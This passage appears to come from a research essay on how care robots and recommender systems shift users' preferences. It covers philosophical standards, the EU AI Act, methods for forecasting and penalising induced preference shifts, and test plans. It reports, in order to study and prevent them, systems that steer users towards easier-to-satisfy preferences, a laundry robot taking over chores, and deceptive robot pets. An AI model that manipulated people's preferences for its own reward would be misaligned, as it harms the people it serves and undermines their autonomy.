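The same gap appears in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026). The paper studies an assistant that sees what a person does but not what she wants, and what she wants may change from round to round. It scores each round by the preference she has in that round, as in real-time reward. That suits a robot trying to keep up with Ana, but the score doesn't depend on whether she changed her preference herself or the robot caused the change.

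Ana could try to train the robot herself, by turning down dinners she would enjoy tonight so that it learns to leave the cooking to her. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models someone doing this with an algorithm that maximises engagement. It finds that a person whose impulses conflict with her real interests has to plan far enough ahead to bring the algorithm into line with those interests. Many care robots are meant for tired or forgetful people, who may be unable to plan that far ahead.

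A company can build a robot without settling every conflict between the objectives. Helping Ana is at least as good as doing nothing by both sets of ratings, so the robot can safely offer to chop the onions. But the objectives conflict over the first dinner, which can't be undone. The robot could handle chores where they don't conflict by itself and leave decisions like the first dinner to a person, who would still need some way to judge whether the change was acceptable.

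## Deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable

Ana now prefers her evenings off, but we can't tell from her ratings whether the robot was right to cook that first dinner. Philosophers debated similar cases long before anyone sold household robots. Some judge a change by its size, some by the person's earlier wishes or later approval, and others by how it came about or what it leaves the person able to do.

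Three cases show where these views disagree. Karim, who is 70, has asked his robot to get him out for a walk every morning and to ignore his excuses. Marta's robot does laundry that she could still do herself. Ilse has dementia and lives in a care home, where a robotic seal calms her when she becomes agitated in the late afternoon. She believes it is alive. (All three are invented.)

### Keeping influence as low as possible

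A company that leases laundry robots has no special authority to decide what its customers should care about, and it profits from some of the changes it could cause. Customers also can't object to changes they haven't noticed. These are good reasons for a robot to change people as little as it can.

But people are still influenced by other things when the robot leaves them alone. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people form preferences by acting, using tools and dealing with one another. Even making a choice can lead people to value what they chose more highly, especially if they were unsure beforehand. Schools deliberately teach fairness, and health services try to make people want to stop smoking. If a robot avoided influencing Karim, his sofa and television would still affect his habits.

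Supporters of low influence can reply that a robot should avoid only the influence its job doesn't require. Marta leased her robot to get clean shirts, so it can carry the basket without trying to start the ironing before she does. This rule is sensible for side effects, but it doesn't determine which jobs are acceptable. Karim's robot is meant to change what he does and Ilse's is meant to change how she feels, so the rule settles very little in their cases.

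### Serving the preferences the person started with

A person's wishes from before the robot arrived are a good standard for judging the company that makes it, because the robot can't have shaped them. Without that standard, the company might change people's wishes to suit its product.

But those wishes may not have been good for her. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. If the chatbot kept serving those preferences, it would encourage the thoughts he came to therapy with, even if he would later have questioned them.

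People may also be unable to judge a life they haven't tried. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches someone something she couldn't have learned without it and changes what she values. Becoming a parent is the usual example. Living with a talking robot is a smaller change, but de Graaf found that people can misjudge in advance how they will relate to one.

Earlier wishes deserve more weight when the later ones are brief. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) gives the example of wanting to spend five minutes on social media. He knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty, and that he will regret it afterwards. If he first installs an app that logs him off after five minutes, he gets what he wanted, minus the cost of the app. Karim's robot does a similar job, though Karim has to put up with its nagging.

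It matters, however, whether Karim is only tempted to stay in bed or has changed his mind about walking:

| When someone asks him | If he is tempted | If he has changed his mind |
|---|---|---|
| The evening before | Wants to walk | Wants to stay in |
| At 7 a.m. | Wants to stay in bed | Wants to stay in bed |
| At noon | Is glad he went, or sorry he didn't | Is annoyed if the robot made him go |

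If Karim is tempted, the robot is helping him do what he wants to do at most other times of the day. If he has changed his mind, it is holding him to a wish he has dropped, which is *preference lock-in*. Pettigrew makes a similar objection to theories that require people to stick to their plans, asking why "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control. Karim says the same thing at seven o'clock in both cases, so someone has to ask him at other times too to find out which is true.

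Some philosophers say that a tempted person's wish doesn't come from his true self. They may be right, but this would be a dangerous principle for a robot company to adopt, because the company could then dismiss any complaint from Karim as not coming from his true self.

How much weight to give Ilse's earlier wishes is a harder question. Suppose she once told her daughter that she would hate for anyone to fool her with a toy. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that what people wanted for their lives while they were competent should govern their care after dementia. Critics reply that the person who now needs comfort no longer holds the view that would deny it to her. Ilse's old remark deserves weight because it was about this kind of situation, but it would be cruel to let it decide how she is cared for on every bad afternoon.

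### Accepting changes the person later endorses

A *nudge* presents a choice in a way that makes people more likely to pick one option, without removing the others or making them much harder to choose. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea, propose judging nudges by whether the people nudged think they are better off. Pettigrew (2023) explains in *Nudging for changing selves* that this means asking what someone would say afterwards if she had all the evidence, plenty of time and no biases. This test is attractive because the person nudged is the judge, and she is better informed than she was before.

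Pettigrew illustrates an objection from Paul and Sunstein with a man who prefers to stay childless. He values his friends and volunteering, but knows that if he adopted a child he would love the child and prefer being a parent. If the government nudges him into adopting, he will be glad of the nudge, so it passes the test, even though the government pushed him towards something he didn't want and changed what he wanted.

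The idealised conditions don't help, because he isn't making a mistake. He could have perfect information and still approve, since he now judges by a parent's values. If he had stayed childless, he would probably have approved of that too. If a person would approve of whichever outcome occurred, we can't use that approval to decide which one to bring about.

A more disturbing example, adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, concerns a woman called Deborah. If she conceives now, while she has a virus, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She will love whichever child she has and not wish for a different one. So if she conceives now, she will be glad she did, but this is clearly a bad reason not to wait.

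Suppose that robots change 200 people, 100 for the better and 100 for the worse, and that the changes also affect how people judge the changes themselves. If 95 of those who are better off approve, and so do 90 of those who are worse off, then only 95 of the 185 people who approve, or 51%, are better off. Since half of all 200 people are better off, we learn almost nothing from their approval. If the changes had not affected people's judgement, and only 20 of those who were worse off had approved, the figure would be 95 out of 115, or 83%. In the first case, disapproval is more informative than approval, since 10 of the 15 people who disapprove are worse off.

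Expecting to approve of an action later is sometimes a good reason to take it. Someone may leave a warm sofa to go for a run because he will be glad he did. He presumably already cares about his health, so he can approve of the run without his values changing. This supports what Karim's robot does, within limits. Pettigrew points out that if a later self's approval were always enough, it would be legitimate to nudge people into any sacrifice that benefits their future selves. The robot could then justifiably make Karim walk for three hours a day.

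An obvious fix is to require that the person approve of the influence both before and after it happens. This protects the childless man, and it would have stopped Ana's robot from cooking. But it also gives the earlier self a veto, so a mild objection now could block something the person would treasure for decades. Pettigrew avoids the veto by weighting the values of a person's different selves and combining them, but someone still has to choose the weights.

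Another repair is to ask what people want to want. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argues that people differ from other animals in having *second-order desires*, or desires about their own desires. A drug addict may crave the drug and also want the craving not to control what they do. Karim already wanted to be someone who wants to walk before the robot did anything, so its influence serves a desire he had, which isn't true when it changes Ana. But Pettigrew objects that second-order desires often change along with the others. The new parent, for example, now prefers being someone who wants to be a parent. It is also unclear why the second-order desire should take priority, since a person could resolve the conflict by giving it up instead.

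The circle is easiest to see when a robot has taken an option away. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster asks why people's wants should decide what they get if those wants have already shrunk to fit what they can have. Keeping the grapes from the fox seems to do him no harm, since he thinks they are sour, but he thinks so only because he can't have them. Likewise, if Marta stopped caring about ironing because the robot always got to the shirts first, the company can't defend the robot by pointing out that she doesn't care.

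People who accept that they can't have something and deliberately teach themselves to want it less may be wise, so not every adjustment of this kind is sour grapes. The fox also wrongly believes that the grapes are sour, and someone can stop wanting them without making that mistake. To judge Marta's case, we need to know whether ironing was really out of her reach, who put it out of reach if it was, and whether she knew what she was giving up.

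Marta's present approval is still a good reason not to force ironing back on her, even though it can't show that the company was right to take ironing away. Pettigrew also suggests that we would get a more useful answer by asking people whether they are glad that someone nudged them, as well as whether they are glad of the choice they made. Marta may love her free Sundays and still be angry to learn that the company chose its software because the software put people off ironing.

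### Judging how the change came about

Nora Ammann, in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann illustrates the difference with two people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and keeps going to concerts until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Both end up with the same taste, so the legitimacy of the change depends on how far each of them directed it and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

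Ammann's third example is closer to life with a robot. A recommender keeps showing Finley videos about jazz, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed with it. Nobody forced the change, but Finley didn't seek it, and the company's interests shaped the recommendations. Ammann considers the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

A fair process seems to need openness, good reasons and freedom to refuse, and a robot can provide one without the others. If it puts apples in front of the biscuits on a shelf, its owner is still free to take a biscuit, but she may take an apple only because it was in front, which is a poor reason. Telling her about the arrangement would make the process more open, but she might then take a biscuit out of annoyance.

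The purpose of a nudge matters too. Pettigrew distinguishes nudging people towards ends they already have from nudging them towards ends that somebody else thinks better. Karim's robot does the former. *Robotic Nudges* (Borenstein and Arkin, 2016) discusses the latter, asking whether companion robots should nudge their owners to be more ethical. An owner might welcome that, but she would need to have agreed to it, and buying the robot doesn't count as agreeing.

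Andriella and colleagues distinguish customisation, where the user chooses the settings, from personalisation, where the robot infers what to change. Settings are easier to see and more clearly the user's own decision, but choosing them takes effort, and people who lack the time, confidence or technical skill may not manage it. A rule that allowed only customised influence would therefore serve Karim better than many of the people who most need help.

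A more serious weakness of judging the process is that a person can agree to every step and still end up badly off. Marta read the contract, knew what the robot did and could have cancelled at any time, but she still lost the strength to climb the stairs. When a badly placed dock leads her to stop ironing, there is hardly any process to judge, because nobody is trying to change her and she never faces a decision.

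A defender can answer that freedom to refuse has to last, so it isn't enough that Marta could have said no in the first month if she can no longer go back by the twelfth. This is a good answer, but it means the process can't be fair unless she keeps certain abilities.

### Protecting abilities whatever the person reports

Martha Nussbaum, in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She relies instead on a list of central human capabilities, things that people should be able to do and to be. Through much of history, many people have preferred not to grant some of these to women. Her approach is useful for judging a robot's influence because a change in someone's tastes can't make a lost ability look like a benefit. The chapter *How should we treat our future selves?* takes a different but compatible view, arguing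 that people have an obligation to preserve their own future agency.

Marta could fairly object that she is 74 and would like her Sundays free. A robot that refused to carry the basket for the good of her legs would be imposing exercise on her in her own home. Any obligation she had to her future self would be hers to meet, and it wouldn't give a leasing company the right to enforce it.

Nussbaum's usual reply to the charge of paternalism is that society should protect what people are able to do and leave them free not to do it. Someone who is fasting still has access to food, unlike someone who is starving. This reply works well for voting or food, but less well for physical strength. Marta will stay able to carry a basket only if she carries baskets or does something equally tiring, so the company can't fully protect both her strength and her freedom not to use it.

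The best compromise is probably to tell her what she is likely to lose while she can still prevent it, and to make sharing the work as easy as handing it over. If she then chooses the free Sunday, that is her decision. Pressing her is easier to justify when she might lose an ability she would need to live without the robot or change her mind about it, such as managing stairs or remembering her pills, than when she might forget how to fold a fitted sheet.

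Other philosophers doubt that people in bad circumstances have really come to prefer them. These people may just be making the best of what is available, and would choose differently if they could. That is a reason to offer Marta a real alternative before deciding that her preferences are the problem. These philosophers add that even someone who has acquired a taste for a worse life is usually better off if that taste is satisfied, which is a reason not to take the robot away from Marta once she is used to it.

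### A seal that someone takes for a pet

Ilse can't follow an explanation of the seal for long, reflect on whether she endorses it, or adjust its settings. The seal doesn't threaten any ability she still has. If anything is wrong, it seems to be that her comfort depends on a false belief.

In *The March of the Robot Dogs*, Sparrow (2002) argues that people must delude themselves about what a robot pet is to benefit much from it. He thinks we have a weak duty to see the world accurately, and that designing robots to encourage the delusion is unethical. It is hard to hold Ilse to this duty, since she can't meet it, but the objection still applies to the designers and carers, who can see what the robot is.

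In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue that a robot can deceive someone without anyone intending it, because what matters is the false belief. They would therefore reject a care home's defence that nobody lied because the staff put the seal in Ilse's lap and said nothing. They also argue that such deception is wrong when it does harm, for instance when people trust a robot too much or use it for care it can't give. By this standard, the seal's big eyes aren't wrong in themselves, but they would contribute to a wrong if the home cut its afternoon staff because Ilse was quiet.

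Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, worries much less about robots that appear to have feelings they lack than about robots that hide abilities they have. A seal that whimpers when Ilse puts it down would be the first kind, and one that secretly recorded her conversations would be the second. The distinction is useful because critics who focus on whether the seal seems alive may forget to ask what it collects. It is less convincing as a general excuse for pretended feelings, because a whimper that keeps Ilse from going to lunch influences her through a false belief.

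The argument that comfort can justify the deception is strong when the alternative is a sedative or an hour of fear. Carers already face this choice when someone with dementia asks for a husband who died years ago, and many think it kinder to talk about him than to say again that he has died. It also matters how much of the comfort comes from the false belief, since holding something warm and soft may soothe even people who know what it is. If Ilse calms down just as well when a carer calls it a robot, there is no need to deceive her. Otherwise, the home is relying on her mistake and should have to show that she benefits a good deal from it.

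The seal seems acceptable for Ilse as long as she can push it away, the staff don't invent stories about it, and people still come to sit with her. Her earlier remark about toys makes this judgment less certain. Her daughter's opinion is useful evidence of what Ilse would have wanted, but the daughter may also be relieved to see her mother calm, and that relief isn't a reason to deceive Ilse.

### What the law forbids

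Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and those that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban on manipulation also requires the technique to appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.

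A company can breach the EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation without intending the harm. In guidelines on the Act's bans, published in February 2025 and formally adopted that July, the European Commission recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques during training, including training on human feedback, without its makers intending it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

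Karim's robot is probably lawful, since he asked for the pressure and knows about it. Ilse's age and illness make her vulnerable, but her seal calms her, which is hard to describe as significant harm. According to the Act's introductory text, the bans also shouldn't affect lawful medical treatment, for example where there is explicit consent. Since August 2026, a separate duty has required makers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A notice wouldn't help Ilse much, since she might forget it within minutes.

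Marta's case depends on what the company did. If the robot merely washed her shirts, the company used no manipulative technique, however weak she became. If the company kept the version of the robot that older customers found hardest to do without, a regulator could argue that it exploited a vulnerability due to age. The company would answer that it sold a convenient machine and compared renewal rates, as many firms do.

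In 2017 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which sets technical standards, began project P7008 to develop a standard for "ethically driven nudging" by robots and other autonomous systems. The project defines nudges as open or hidden suggestions or manipulations designed to influence what users do or feel. *Ethically Aligned Design*, IEEE's 2019 guidance, recommends that nudging be opt-in and that systems keep records so that people can find out how, why and by whom they were nudged. It also calls for extra protection where nudges alter long-term behaviour or where consent may not be enough. IEEE standards and guidance are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

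### Slow changes that nobody intended

These rules fit a robot that talks a confused man into a subscription much better than one that gradually takes over Marta's housework. The AI Act allows for harm that accumulates over time, but a regulator would still have to find a manipulative technique or an exploited vulnerability, and a year of help with the laundry may involve neither. IEEE's definition of a nudge has a similar gap, because it covers influence that somebody designed, and nobody designed the dock to end Marta's ironing.

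Harm would also be difficult to prove. By comparing people with and without a laundry robot, a researcher can estimate how many people the robot has weakened, but can't identify them. That estimate might be enough to show that a product is reasonably likely to cause harm, but not enough for Marta to show that it had harmed her. A regulator would need a comparison group to get the estimate.

Some changes matter even though they don't look like harm. If Marta's son stops visiting on Sundays because there is no longer a basket to carry, neither of them has made a decision that would count as distorted under the law, and both may say they are satisfied. Ana's new taste for evenings off is similar, since it is a loss only by the standards she used to have.

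There is a good argument for leaving part of this gap open. Washing machines and lifts have also made people weaker and changed what they expect, and a law against every unintended change of habit would forbid most useful inventions. But unlike the maker of a washing machine, some companies can record how customers react to a robot and revise it every few weeks in response. Such a company is able to notice that its customers are losing the ability to climb stairs. It would be reasonable to require it to look for changes like this and act on what it finds, even where punishing it for causing them would be unreasonable.

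## Testing a robot's effect on preferences before release

Some changes can't be undone once a robot has caused them, as with Ana's first dinner, so a company should look for them before it sells the robot. Customer data can't settle the matter, because nobody has lived with the new software yet. The most fully worked-out method dates from 2022 and concerns recommender systems. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed forecasting how a new recommender would change people's preferences and then training it to change them less. (Carroll also led the 2024 paper on the eight objectives.)

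### Forecasting where a recommender would take people

The researchers describe each item, and each person's preferences, as a list of numbers. To get the item's value to the person, they multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. If *x* is the item and *u* the preferences, the value is *u*·*x*. The company then takes five steps:

1. It collects logs of what its earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose.
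2. It trains a model to predict each next choice. The model estimates the person's preferences at that moment, and a fixed rule turns the estimate into a predicted choice. To predict well, the model has to learn how preferences move after people see things.
3. It simulates the new recommender. The recommender picks what to show, the model guesses what the person would choose, and the guess joins her history before the next round. Many such runs give a forecast of her preferences.
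4. It compares the forecast with *safe shifts*, which are changes in preference that the designers are willing to trust.
5. It trains the recommender with a penalty for departing from the safe shifts.

The people in the logs had already used the old recommenders, which may have changed their preferences. The researchers therefore trained another model to infer a person's starting preferences from her later choices, so that they could simulate her history under a different system.

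The method used two kinds of safe shift: no change from the initial preferences, and the change that would happen if a recommender picked items at random. It is deliberately cautious, so it also penalises good changes that nobody thought to list.

### A calculation with two items

The distance between the forecast and a safe shift is

*D* = Σ E[*x*(t)·*u*(t) − *x*(t)·*u*ˢᵃᶠᵉ(t)]

Here *x*(t) is what the person chooses at step *t* under the new system, *u*(t) is her preferences by then, and *u*ˢᵃᶠᵉ(t) is what her preferences would have been on the safe path. E is the average over chance, and Σ is the sum over steps.

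Suppose Marta's companion robot still suggests either cards, written (1, 0), or music, written (0, 1). Left alone, her preferences would stay at (0.6, 0.8), meaning she likes music a bit more. The new software would move them to (1, 0), so she would care only for cards.

| Evening | Value to the changed Marta | Value to the unchanged Marta | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
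| Music | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Thirty evenings of cards after the change give a distance of 12. In training, the researchers gave equal weight to an item's value under the person's current preferences, her initial preferences and those she would have had with the random recommender. For Marta, the last two are the same. An evening of cards after the change scores 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, while an evening of music with Marta unchanged scores 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4. The robot would score higher by changing her if only her current preferences counted (1 against 0.8), but the penalty makes it score higher by leaving her alone.

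One weakness of the formula is that positive and negative differences can cancel out. Two evenings of cards and one of music give 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0, although Marta has lost all interest in music. An evaluator should therefore look at the forecast preferences as well as the total. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures of distance could easily replace theirs.

### What the simulations showed

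The researchers tested the method on simulated people whose preferences drifted towards whatever they expected the recommender to show them. Some preferences made people's choices more consistent and so easier to satisfy, which gave a recommender with a long horizon something to gain by moving people there. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated runs, for systems trained and judged with full knowledge of how these people's preferences changed:

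| System | By the preferences it induced | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A company that looked only at current satisfaction would pick the system that scored 7.49. But judged by the tastes people started with, what they chose from that system had a slightly negative value. The penalty fixed most of this but reduced engagement by nearly 30%. The researchers call that reduction slight, though a company might disagree.

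Real companies don't know how preferences change, so the researchers also trained systems using only the model learned from logs. The penalised version did almost as well, scoring 5.48 by induced preferences and 5.61 by initial ones. The learned model was less reliable for evaluating systems. For the unpenalised system in the table, it estimated a score of 2.05 by the preferences people would have had under a random recommender, but the true score was −1.09. It still ranked each penalised system above its unpenalised counterpart. A company could therefore use such a model to choose between two very different versions, but not to certify that either is harmless.

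### What the method takes for granted

All the users were simulated, and they had to choose something every time. The researchers assumed they knew the rule people use to choose. Under this rule, the chance of choosing an item is proportional to how common it is among those on offer, multiplied by *e* to the power β*u*·*x*. The number β sets how consistently people follow their preferences.

If the robot offers the unchanged Marta both activities equally, she picks music 55% of the time when β is 1 and 69% when β is 4. A log in which she picks music 69% of the time could therefore reflect a mild preference followed consistently or a strong one followed erratically. Her choices alone can't show which without some assumed rule for how people choose. In the simulations, a somewhat wrong rule did little harm. Worse rules did more harm, but they also predicted choices badly, which would give a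 company some warning.

The test was also easier than a real one because half of the 10,000 logged histories came from a recommender that behaved exactly like the random one 80% of the time. The model's data therefore included many examples close to the safe shift it had to forecast. A robot company has no such logs, because its robots collect data only in the homes that have them.

### What has followed since 2022

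In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) used Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to measure how hard it was for people to change their preferences, and found that it had become harder. The analysis covered only people whose preferences had changed, and a 20-year trend can't show that Amazon's recommender was the cause. The study still suggests a useful extra test for robots, which is whether people whose preferences have changed can easily change them back.

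Simulated users have also become more elaborate, and many now run on language models. *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives them fatigue, moods and shifting preferences, and adjusts their behaviour to match real logs. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each simulated user has one profile based on real history and another that changes with what the recommender shows. But realistic behaviour can hide errors. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) reports that a setting meant to control only how long a simulated user browses also changed what the user liked, which distorted the satisfaction scores.

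A simulation also has to let the recommender keep learning. Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect of the Chinese bedtime campaign to retraining, so a simulation with a fixed recommender would have missed it.

### Removing the incentive instead of measuring the shift

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to make sure that the system gains nothing by causing any change in people's preferences, so the designer doesn't have to decide which changes are bad.

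Their tool is a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. (Farquhar and colleagues also used it in 2025 to analyse *MONA*, the method that relies on an overseer's approval.) Marta's laundry robot can affect her rating along two paths:

- the robot's action → the state of the shirts → her rating
- the robot's action → what she minds about → her rating

A system has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its action, through that thing, to its score. A *path-specific objective* removes the path through Marta's preferences from the calculation used in training. It scores each action by the rating she would give if her preferences had developed as they would under some default action. (Creased shirts might also change what she minds about, so the calculation ignores that arrow too.)

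In the laundry example near the start, the takeover policy beat the helper policy by 400 points to 364 over 52 weeks. If Marta's preferences would otherwise have stayed the same, a path-specific objective scores the takeover at her original rating of 4 every week, or 208 in all, so the helper policy wins.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path. An ordinary robot pushes him into the river and scores 10. The path-specific robot takes the long way round and scores 1, because it plans as if he would still be standing there after a push. If he falls in by accident, it takes the short path, because it bases each new decision on the current situation. Similarly, a path-specific laundry robot wouldn't try to put Marta off ironing, but it would adapt if she went off it anyway. Adapting makes *preference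 lock-in* less likely, but it also means the robot accepts any change it has caused by accident.

### When influence still happens

Removing the arrow changes only the calculation. In Marta's home, the robot's actions still affect what she wants. If it folds well, she may stop ironing, even though the robot gains nothing from that.

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in the news simulation built by Krueger and colleagues. The objectives slowed the drift in readers' interests without meaningfully reducing the recommender's accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even a recommender that chose at random changed readers' interests somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it showed readers the same topics more often.

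The method is therefore safe only if people's preferences are *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides. Household habits look much less stable, given that Roomba owners changed their rugs to suit the robot.

A path-specific objective also needs a forecast of how preferences would develop under the default action. Experiments generally can't isolate the effect along one path over several steps, so the designer has to rely on a simulation or further assumptions. With this kind of objective, the company doesn't have to decide which changes are bad, but it still has to model how people change.

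### Finding a baseline for a home

A random recommender is a tolerable stand-in for having no recommender, because people still see a mixture of things and choose among them. A robot that acted at random might iron the cat. Its owner would shut it in a cupboard, and her preferences about robots would change a good deal. A company needs something else to compare with, and three candidates are available:

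| Comparison | What a difference would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Similar households on a waiting list | The total effect of having the robot | Whether the robot's learning contributed |
| The same robot with personalisation switched off | The effect of adapting to the individual | Changes that any such robot would cause |
| Simulated residents | What the robot would do if people changed in the way the designer assumed | Any way of changing that the designer left out |

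A control group of people still waiting for their robot comes closest to the *no-robot baseline*. Comparing robots with personalisation switched on and off is better for finding *steering*, because both groups have a robot but only one group's robot adapts to them. Switching off personalisation must disable everything the robot has learned about the person. Both versions must also do the chores equally well, or people may be reacting to the quality of the work rather than to personalisation. Switching off personalisation does not remove what the company learned from other customers and built into every robot.

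The two comparisons work best together. Suppose that over six months, 10 of 100 people on the waiting list stop wanting to do their own ironing, compared with 25 of 100 with the plain robot and 40 of 100 with the personalised one. The robot then accounts for about 15 cases in 100 and personalisation for another 15. Because of chance variation, the true effect of personalisation with 100 homes in each group could plausibly be an increase of anywhere from 2 to 28 percentage points. With 40 homes in each group and the same percentages, it could be anything from a 5-point reduction to a 35-point increase.

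### Can simulated residents change their minds?

Developers can test a robot on simulated residents for little money, and nobody gets hurt if the robot manipulates them. For *COOPERA*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025) built ten simulated residents to test robots that learn to help someone over several days. Every hour from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., a language model generates the resident's intention from a personality and profile, the time, the rooms and what the resident has done so far that day. The robot watches, guesses what would help, and gets feedback in the evening.

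The simulated residents are realistic in some respects. The researchers recorded the intentions of six real people for five days and had the model simulate people with the same traits. Descriptions of the real and simulated people's intentions scored 0.81 for similarity, compared with 0.55 when the model had no personal profile.

But the simulated residents' preferences in COOPERA can't change. Each resident's profile is fixed, the record of their actions resets every morning, and the robot's help isn't an input to the model that generates what they want next. The residents therefore never get used to the robot, even as it learns about them, and even a highly manipulative robot would pass a test for preference shifts. The original research was designed to study whether robots could learn what people want, so this isn't a fault in it.

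One of its experiments is relevant to the off switch. When the robot could no longer infer a resident's traits, its success rate fell from 0.505 to 0.481 if it served one person in one home, and from 0.439 to 0.239 if it rotated among several people. Someone who lives alone might therefore lose little from less personalisation. The experiment is only partly comparable to using the off switch, since the robot could still use its record of what the resident had done.

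Newer simulations have similar limits. The residents in *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) also have persistent traits, and its "No-Ask" robot stops asking questions but keeps learning from past days. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) tests a home assistant on simulated Californians who prioritize either comfort or using less air conditioning. Those priorities are fixed by design, and the paper describes its results as a "design hypothesis". *E2SIM* (2026) comes closer to what a company would need because its characters' goals, plans and knowledge change as they interact with a shared world. It simulated them for 60 days, but only in a single run and with their basic characteristics held constant.

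In a simulation, a company could let the robot's actions change a resident's profile, but someone would have to write the rule for how it changes. If the rule makes people like whatever they do often, the simulation will show habits turning into preferences. The best use of such a model is probably to try many rules and find which would make the robot dangerous. Field data can then help show which rules are realistic.

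### A test plan

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, recommend testing care robots in stages, from simulation through laboratory trials and pilots to long-term use. The core measures they propose include near misses, false alarms, staff workload and minutes of use, but not changes in what residents want or can do. A plan that adds these could have four stages:

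1. **Draw the paths.** The company lists every way in which the robot's actions can reach the score, including the renewals that managers use to choose between versions. If a path runs through the customer's preferences, it should change the score or remove the path from training. Finding no such path rules out an incentive to steer, but not influence as a side effect.
2. **Simulate residents who can change.** Some should come to like what they do often, some should give up and stop objecting, some should never change, and a few should be unusually easy to persuade. The simulation should run for at least as long as a lease and include the company's own updates. If the robot steers people under any plausible rule, that is enough reason to redesign it. If it doesn't, the company may move on to real people, and nothing more.
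3. **Try it in a laboratory.** Volunteers check that they can refuse help, switch off personalisation and get their old settings back. Success justifies putting the robot in a few homes. It can't show what a year with the robot would do.
4. **Run a pilot in homes.** The company randomly assigns willing households to the personalised robot, the plain one or the waiting list, and freezes the software for six months. It measures habits, skills and preferences separately, and asks every group the same questions in the same way. The wording matters because, as Kanwal and Tran point out, people's stated preferences depend partly on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or price the options.

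The company should decide before the pilot how large a change would matter, and which changes customers have asked for. The results would then justify different decisions:

| Result of the pilot | What it justifies |
|---|---|
| Unwanted changes are more common with the personalised robot than with the plain one | Releasing it without personalisation, if the plain version is acceptable, or redesigning it |
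| Both robots cause the same unwanted changes, compared with the waiting list | Redesigning the robot's basic job, since switching off personalisation won't help |
| The groups differ little, and the range of uncertainty excludes any change that would matter | Releasing this version to similar households, with evidence for six months of use |
| The groups differ little, but the range is wide | A larger pilot, not a claim that the robot is safe |

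The company should also look at the largest individual changes in each group, since averages can hide them. A pilot among people like Marta would not justify selling the robot to a care home for people like Ilse, who may be easier to influence and less able to report the influence.

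## Limiting influence in use and withdrawing the robot

A six-month pilot provides little evidence about a robot's third year in a home. By then the company will have updated the software many times, and the owner will be older. So even a robot that passes its tests needs rules that limit its influence in daily use, and a plan for taking it away.

Researchers have tested few such rules in homes. Andriella and colleagues offer the fullest set, which they drew from earlier research and from workshops that included debates among sixteen experts. Their framework covers six phases of a personalised robot's life: design, data collection, modelling, interaction, evaluation and retirement. They illustrate it with an imagined robot that gives mental exercises to older people with mild cognitive impairment. The robot would adapt only the exercises, the reminders and the style of encouragement, and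 store only information relevant to the task. The example shows how to use the framework but is not evidence that such a robot would influence people less.

### Settings the person makes and changes the robot infers

Suppose a companion robot detects that Marta rarely answers before nine and stops speaking to her in the early morning. She doesn't have to look for a setting, but she may think the robot is broken or not notice the change.

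A sensible compromise is for the robot to suggest the change and wait for her to agree. Andriella and colleagues recommend that people should be able to see what a robot has recorded and inferred about them, ask why it did something, and pause, reset or overrule it. They would also require human approval for some unprompted behaviour that could make people less independent, such as unnecessary reminders. The drawback is more questions. Someone who gets five a day will probably start saying yes to all of them, and someone with memory problems may forget what she agreed to. It seems best to ask only about changes that would be hard to notice or undo, such as dropping an activity altogether.

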